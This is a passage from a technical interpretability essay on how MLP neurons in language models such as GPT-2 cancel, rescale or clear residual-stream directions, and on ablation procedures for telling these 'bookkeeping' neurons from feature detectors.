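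Of the neurons in this section, an attention-switching neuron comes closest to saving space in the residual stream. It deletes nothing, but it can stop a head from adding unneeded output that the model would otherwise have to clear away. It could equally serve to keep irrelevant information from affecting the prediction, which would be useful in a stream of any size.

### Very large values at the first token

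The first token often has an unusually long residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, while the streams at other tokens are close to ten times shorter. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a related pattern in which a few entries of the stream become huge in the early layers and shrink again near the end.

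The late reduction is a natural place to look for neurons that control scale, because the amount to subtract is predictable when the first position holds a start marker.

Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium are active at the start marker, and they found 105 such neurons that recur across training runs. These neurons could write the large values, remove them, or do neither. Baroni and colleagues trace the main increase to attention in layer 3, so neurons may not be the main source of the large values in this model. They do not trace a later decrease to any component.

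None of this identifies which neurons reduce the large values. To find them, one could measure how strongly each late-layer neuron's output opposes those values at the first token, then ablate the neurons with the strongest effect and check whether the values remain after the last layer. The ablation would have to replace each neuron's activation with zero or its value at another position, because using its average over first tokens would change nothing.

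It is also unclear how much the model depends on the large values. In the GPT-2 medium without normalization, the length of the first token's stream stayed between about 300 and 500 across all layers. Baroni and colleagues added a training penalty for uneven lengths, but they saw the same change in runs without it. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%. Most attention sinks therefore remained without the huge values, and heads could still use the first token as an off switch. Any late neurons that had been cancelling those values would have far less to cancel, so comparing neurons' weights and activations in the two versions would be another way to find them.

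## How to tell a bookkeeping neuron from a feature detector

Bookkeeping neurons and feature detectors differ in what their outputs do. A feature detector adds a direction that later components or the unembedding use as information, while a bookkeeping neuron is useful for what it removes, weakens or rescales. Knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to tell which type it is, because every neuron detects something. For example, an entropy neuron whose activation rises on repeated text detects repetition, and a neuron that clears a leftover direction detects that direction.

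### Two kinds of neuron, or two descriptions

On one view, bookkeeping neurons and feature detectors are different kinds of neuron. Entropy neurons are the best example of the bookkeeping kind. In GPT-2 small, they are in the last layer and write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so nothing downstream can use their output as a feature.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) uses the key-value account, in which every neuron first detects a pattern and then writes a vector. On this view, "detector" describes what a neuron reads and "bookkeeping" what it writes, so one neuron can be both. A neuron can also have two jobs at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which lists memory management among the possible jobs of MLP layers, suggests that a neuron that detects the phrase "Eiffel Tower" may also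 add the information that the text is about something in Paris. OPT's "weather" neuron similarly cancels the current word and predicts the next one.

If bookkeeping neurons and feature detectors are two kinds of neuron, the cancelling part of the output should account for nearly all of some neurons' usefulness and almost none of the others'. If the terms are only two descriptions of the same neurons, most neurons should fall somewhere in between. Researchers do not seem to have measured this for a whole layer. GPT-2's weights support the second view, since even the neurons whose output weights most oppose their input weights write substantially in directions they do not read.

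### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Both views require a single neuron to have a specific function, which is doubtful if the model spreads its features over many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites the short explanations that GPT-4 wrote for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, classifiers that used only a few neurons recognized false statements poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%.

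Gated models may make bookkeeping neurons harder to tell from feature detectors. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) studies small transformers on tasks such as adding numbers modulo a fixed number. A neuron in such a model can respond cleanly to a single frequency, with its activation rising and falling like a wave as the sum increases. In the gated models, this structure was present in the weights but not in the activations of single neurons.

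The objection is especially strong for bookkeeping. A layer can delete a direction through many neurons that individually look nothing like deleters, and the gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied do most of their cancelling through neurons with closed gates.

Other evidence also suggests that neurons are a reasonable unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that single neurons detect compound words such as "social security" better than random mixtures of neurons do, which would be surprising if features were unrelated to individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct singular or plural verb. Earlier work had compared learned features with the outputs of MLP layers, in which no axis is special. When Arora and colleagues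 used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

These results show that neurons are useful for tracing a computation, but not that each neuron has only one job. So it makes sense to ask what a particular part of a neuron's output does, and to test neurons in groups as well as individually.

### Knowledge neurons in GPT-2's last layer

Two preprints on GPT-2 small show how hard it is to classify neurons, even with ablations. In 2022, Dai and colleagues had linked "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model, to particular facts. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up how much the answer's score responds.

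In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied this method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, taking the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, so each is unlikely to store one particular fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one.

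Balogh concludes that these neurons do not store facts. In his account, attention has already written the answer to the residual stream, and the MLP layer amplifies or suppresses it. The first claim is well supported for this layer of this model, but earlier MLP layers could still store facts.

The evidence that the neurons respond to an answer already in the stream is weaker. Many of them push the prediction towards function words such as "the", which can follow most factual prompts. Zeroing these neurons would therefore raise the answer's probability even if they responded only to the prompt's grammar. Balogh also ablated attention heads, which lowered the answer's probability by 1.4 points, but he doesn't report how this affected the neurons. Supporting his account would require removing the answer from the stream and checking whether the neurons' activations change.

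In the other preprint, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) describes a single neuron in the same layer, neuron 2123, as "not a feature detector in the usual sense". It is active on 94.7% of tokens where seven other neurons are all silent, and on 0.5% of tokens where all seven are active. Balogh interprets it as a monitor of whether the seven agree. But zeroing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so there is no evidence that its output has any function, whether bookkeeping or representing a feature.

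The neuron may also just detect a kind of token on which the other seven are inactive. The two preprints differ on which tokens those are. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes them as function words such as "the" and "to", while *Darkness Visible* reports that 27% are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and that function words are common where all seven neurons are active. The preprints also differ on how often neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1 (6.2% of tokens in one, 11.3% in the other), although both use the same model and the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

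*Darkness Visible* and *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* also seem to disagree about the whole layer. According to *Darkness Visible*, the layer is counterproductive where all seven neurons are active, because it lowers the right token's probability by 0.020 on average. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, removing the layer at such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both can be true, because a layer can lower the average probability of the right token and still lower the average loss. Suppose it lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.80 in one text and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 in another. The average probability falls by 0.03, but the average loss also falls, by about 0.75. So the layer may be hedging, as many late neurons do, and skipping it at these tokens, as Balogh suggests, could make the model worse.

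Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 medium or large, and he says it may be peculiar to small models. However, the results he reports are for layer 11, which is the last layer of GPT-2 small but only about halfway through GPT-2 medium. He also looked at neuron 2123 in the medium model, although neurons with the same number in different models do not correspond. He later predicted that the pattern would appear in the last layer of larger models, but has not tested this.

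### Does linearity identify feature neurons?

Clancy (2023) proposed a simpler test in *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, a question on the forum LessWrong. He guessed that neurons that represent features respond more linearly to their inputs than neurons that transform data. The test fits a linear regression to each neuron and treats a high R² (the share of variance that the fit explains) as a sign that the neuron represents features. Clancy reported no experiments and asked for corrections, but the only answer was a list of papers to read.

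In a transformer's MLP layer, testing how well a linear function fits a neuron's output would mostly measure how often the neuron is active. Ignoring normalization, a ReLU neuron that is active on every token is exactly linear, with an R² of 1. For one that is active on only 1% of tokens and has normally distributed pre-activations, R² is about 0.05. Detecting a specific feature usually requires a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive when the feature is absent. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) is active only when two features of strength 1 are both present.

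The test could therefore label some of the best candidates for bookkeeping as feature neurons, because most neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that are active on very many tokens have nearly opposite input and output weights. Clancy recognized a similar problem with neurons that only pass information along, and suggested that their focus on one input dimension could identify them. That would not distinguish them from a neuron that cancels a single direction, because such a neuron also reads only one direction.

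### A procedure

A better test follows the direction that the neuron is supposed to remove. Suppose that a head in layer 5 writes a direction u of length 1, and that a neuron in layer 12 seems to cancel it. Each of these steps rules out a different explanation:

1. Compare the neuron's weights with a chance baseline. If its output weights oppose its input weights much more than in mismatched pairs from the same layer, neither accident nor a lean shared by the whole layer is a likely explanation. A neuron that fails this step may still cancel u, especially in a gated model.

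2. Find the upstream writer. The neuron's reading is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Each term is the component's activation times the dot product of its output vector with w_in, divided by the normalization's scale. If the layer 5 head supplies most of the reading, the neuron is not just responding to many small overlaps between other features.

3. Measure u before and after layer 12, with the mean at each position subtracted. The projection ratio can be used for this. Subtracting the mean rules out the removal of a constant. The neuron's own share is its activation times w_out · u, and comparing it with the total change shows whether other neurons did most of the work. Random directions need the same measurement, because MLP layers shrink many directions somewhat.

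4. Ablate the writer and see whether the neuron stops. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component could drive both, in which case the neuron would oppose the head's output without responding to it. If so, the neuron's activation would stay the same when the head's output disappears from its input.

5. Ablate the neuron, then check whether u persists and what goes wrong. If later layers remove u anyway, the neuron was not needed for that. If u persists and nothing gets worse, removing it served no purpose.

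6. Repeat all this on varied prompts, including texts where u is present but the neuron is silent. This rules out an effect that depends on one kind of text. The test prompts should also differ from those used to choose the neuron, because the most extreme of thousands of neurons will look less extreme on new text.

The ablations in steps 4 and 5 can mislead if they change too much at once. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing activations with zero. They suggest holding normalization fixed, or using path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another along a chosen route. In the example, path patching would subtract the head's output from the neuron's input and leave every other component's input unchanged.

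It also helps to add more of the direction, not just remove it. Rushing and Nanda did something similar with attention heads by adding three times a head's output to the stream that the head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the right token's score. Adding extra u before layer 12 should likewise make a cancelling neuron write more of −u. If the neuron frees space, it should do so even in texts where u does not normally occur.

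In step 5, removing the whole neuron also removes everything else it writes. A cleaner test removes only the cancelling part of its output weights:

new w_out = w_out − (w_out · u) × u

For example, if u = (1, 0) and w_out = (−0.8, 0.6), removing the component along u leaves output weights of (0, 0.6). If this change causes nearly all the harm that removing the whole neuron does, the neuron is useful because it cancels u. If it causes almost no harm, and the harm from removing the whole neuron comes from losing the 0.6, the neuron is better described as a feature detector whose output happens to partly oppose what it reads. This comparison comes closest to deciding whether a neuron does bookkeeping.

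### What each job predicts

A neuron that cancels a vector u could be freeing space, removing interference, revising a prediction or controlling scale. If the neuron's output is useful, ablating it raises the loss in all four cases, so telling them apart requires finding where the harm occurs. One way is to leave u in the stream at layer 12 and subtract it by hand later. Subtracting u just before the unembedding repairs all the damage if u only distorts the token scores, but not if it disrupts the computation in layers 13 to 20.

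| Job | Where the cancelled signal comes from | When the neuron acts | What goes wrong without it | What repairs the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing space | an earlier component, whose output other layers have already used | wherever the leftover occurs | later components that reuse the same directions misread them | subtracting u right after the layer, but not just before the unembedding |
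| Removing interference | overlap with other features, with no component that wrote u as a feature | when the overlapping features are present and u's own feature is absent | later components respond as if the absent feature were present | subtracting the false reading right after the layer |
| Revising a prediction | an earlier component that raised the scores of certain tokens | when the context contradicts the earlier guess | those tokens' scores are too high | subtracting u just before the unembedding |
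| Controlling scale | any component that writes something large | whenever that part of the stream is large | all other signals are too weak after normalization | keeping the normalization's divisor at its usual value |

Freeing space makes the most specific prediction, which is that without the deletion, errors should be concentrated in the later components that read directions overlapping with u. Suppose a neuron in layer 15 writes a new feature with strength 3, along a direction whose dot product with u is 0.5. If 4u is still in the stream, a later neuron that reads the new feature gets 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 instead of 3. A neuron that reads a direction perpendicular to both still gets the right value, apart from the effect of normalization. If all readings shrink by the same factor, controlling scale is the better explanation.

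The bookkeeping explanation also requires evidence that the model has finished using u, which one could get by deleting u by hand at different layers. Deleting it before the neuron acts should hurt the model's performance, because some component still needs it. If deleting u right after layer 5 doesn't hurt performance, no later component needed it, so the neuron wasn't clearing it up after use.

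The jobs can still be hard to separate. A neuron that removes the "river" sense of "bank" in a text about loans also prevents later components from misreading the stream, and it would take varied prompts to show that the neuron removes that sense only in some contexts. One neuron may also do two jobs. For example, canceling a large leftover signal prevents misreadings and makes every other signal stronger after normalization.

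### Finding the writer

Three methods from 2026 make parts of this procedure easier. Knittel and Pfister rank all the earlier neurons and attention outputs that could influence a given neuron, which helps with step 2. Their score for each one is:

relevance = (its output vector · w_in)² × variance of its activation after normalization

They tested the ranking on four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B by keeping only a neuron's highest-ranked inputs and replacing the rest with their averages. With the top 5% of inputs, the resulting readings separated active from inactive cases with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers, meaning a randomly chosen active case had a higher reading than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90% of the time. With a random 25% of inputs, the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.86.

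A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 possible inputs, so 5% is still more than 2,000. Knittel and Pfister also note that their test shows which inputs are sufficient, not which are necessary. The ranking therefore identifies candidates, and only ablating a candidate can show that the neuron depends on it.

The score also favours inputs that write varying amounts across tokens. An input with a dot product of 0.4 and a variance of 4 scores 0.64, while one with a dot product of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores only 0.008 because it writes nearly the same amount at every token. This helps when searching for the source of leftover information, because a constant carries no information. But a neuron that controls scale may cancel such a constant, and the ranking would miss the input that wrote it. The test also keeps normalization fixed, so it does not measure how an input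 affects the neuron by changing the stream's length.

For a gated neuron, one should rank the inputs to w_in and w_gate separately. In conditional deletion, the component that writes the deleted direction affects the w_in reading, while the components that establish the context affect the w_gate reading.

### Following the effects

Circuit tracing, which Arora and colleagues applied to neurons, could help identify which later components a neuron affects. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to a chosen difference in scores, such as that between "are" and "is", and how strongly neurons influence one another. Arora and colleagues then tested their circuits on the unmodified model. They replaced the activations of all neurons outside each circuit with averages to see whether the circuit was sufficient, and replaced those inside it to see whether it left anything out.

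To make the estimates fast, the method treats some parts of the model as fixed. It holds the normalization divisor constant, so it would miss most of the effect of entropy neurons. It also freezes how heads distribute their attention, so it would miss neurons that switch heads off.

Gated neurons that cancel a head's effect cause another problem. Such a neuron multiplies two readings, and the method halves the influence that passes through each. Suppose a head adds 2 to a score and a gated neuron cancels 1.8 of it, with a gate that does not depend on the head. The head's net effect is 0.2, but the method would credit it with 1.1, because it subtracts only half of the cancelled amount from the head's credit and assigns the other half to whatever affects the gate. The ablations on the unmodified model don't have this problem, but the halving could affect which neurons the method selects to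 ablate.

The choice of prompts matters too. When Arora and colleagues compared pairs of sentences, they multiplied each neuron's estimated influence by the difference in its activation between the two. A neuron that removes the same leftover from both sentences would score zero. A pair meant to find neurons that clear u should therefore differ in whether u is present.

### Separating the parts of a neuron's output

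A neuron that cancels one thing and writes another is easier to test if its weights can be split into parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with ROTATE, a method that needs no text. It rotates a weight vector towards a direction that strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects most others, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then excludes those tokens and repeats the search. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds per vector and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

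One study tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel of a neuron's gate weights, then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the examples that fitted. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 17% to 25% for random baselines. The best scores for features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features) ranged from 34% to 49%.

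To look for bookkeeping, one would apply ROTATE to both w_in and w_out and check for a channel that appears in both with opposite signs. This channel would suggest a direction u for the procedure. Avrahamy and colleagues also remove single channels from a neuron's weights, using the same subtraction that isolates the cancelling part in step 5. They found that removing a channel usually suppressed one part of the neuron's behaviour and left the others intact.

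ROTATE is less suited to the neurons that the argument from crowding predicts, because it searches for directions that single out particular tokens, and a leftover in the middle of a model may not correspond to any. The channels it finds for an entropy neuron would also be uninformative, because the neuron's output has almost no direct effect on the vocabulary. The method is most useful for neurons that revise predictions, which are already the easiest to study.

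### How far existing studies go

No study appears to have applied the whole procedure to an MLP neuron. Rushing and Nanda came closest by studying last-layer neurons that erase less when an earlier head is ablated. But they measured direct effects on token scores, which they describe as a strong limitation, and did not follow a direction through the residual stream. They also could not test for harm to later components, because none follow the last layer.

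Janiak and colleagues followed an output through the stream and showed that the attention heads erasing it respond to it, but they did not study MLP neurons in this way. They also did not subtract the mean or test what goes wrong when the output remains. Ahmad and colleagues showed that some neurons oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, but mainly for signals about whether a statement is true. Showing that an MLP neuron frees space would require leaving its target direction intact in the middle of a model and finding that later components misread the directions they share with it.
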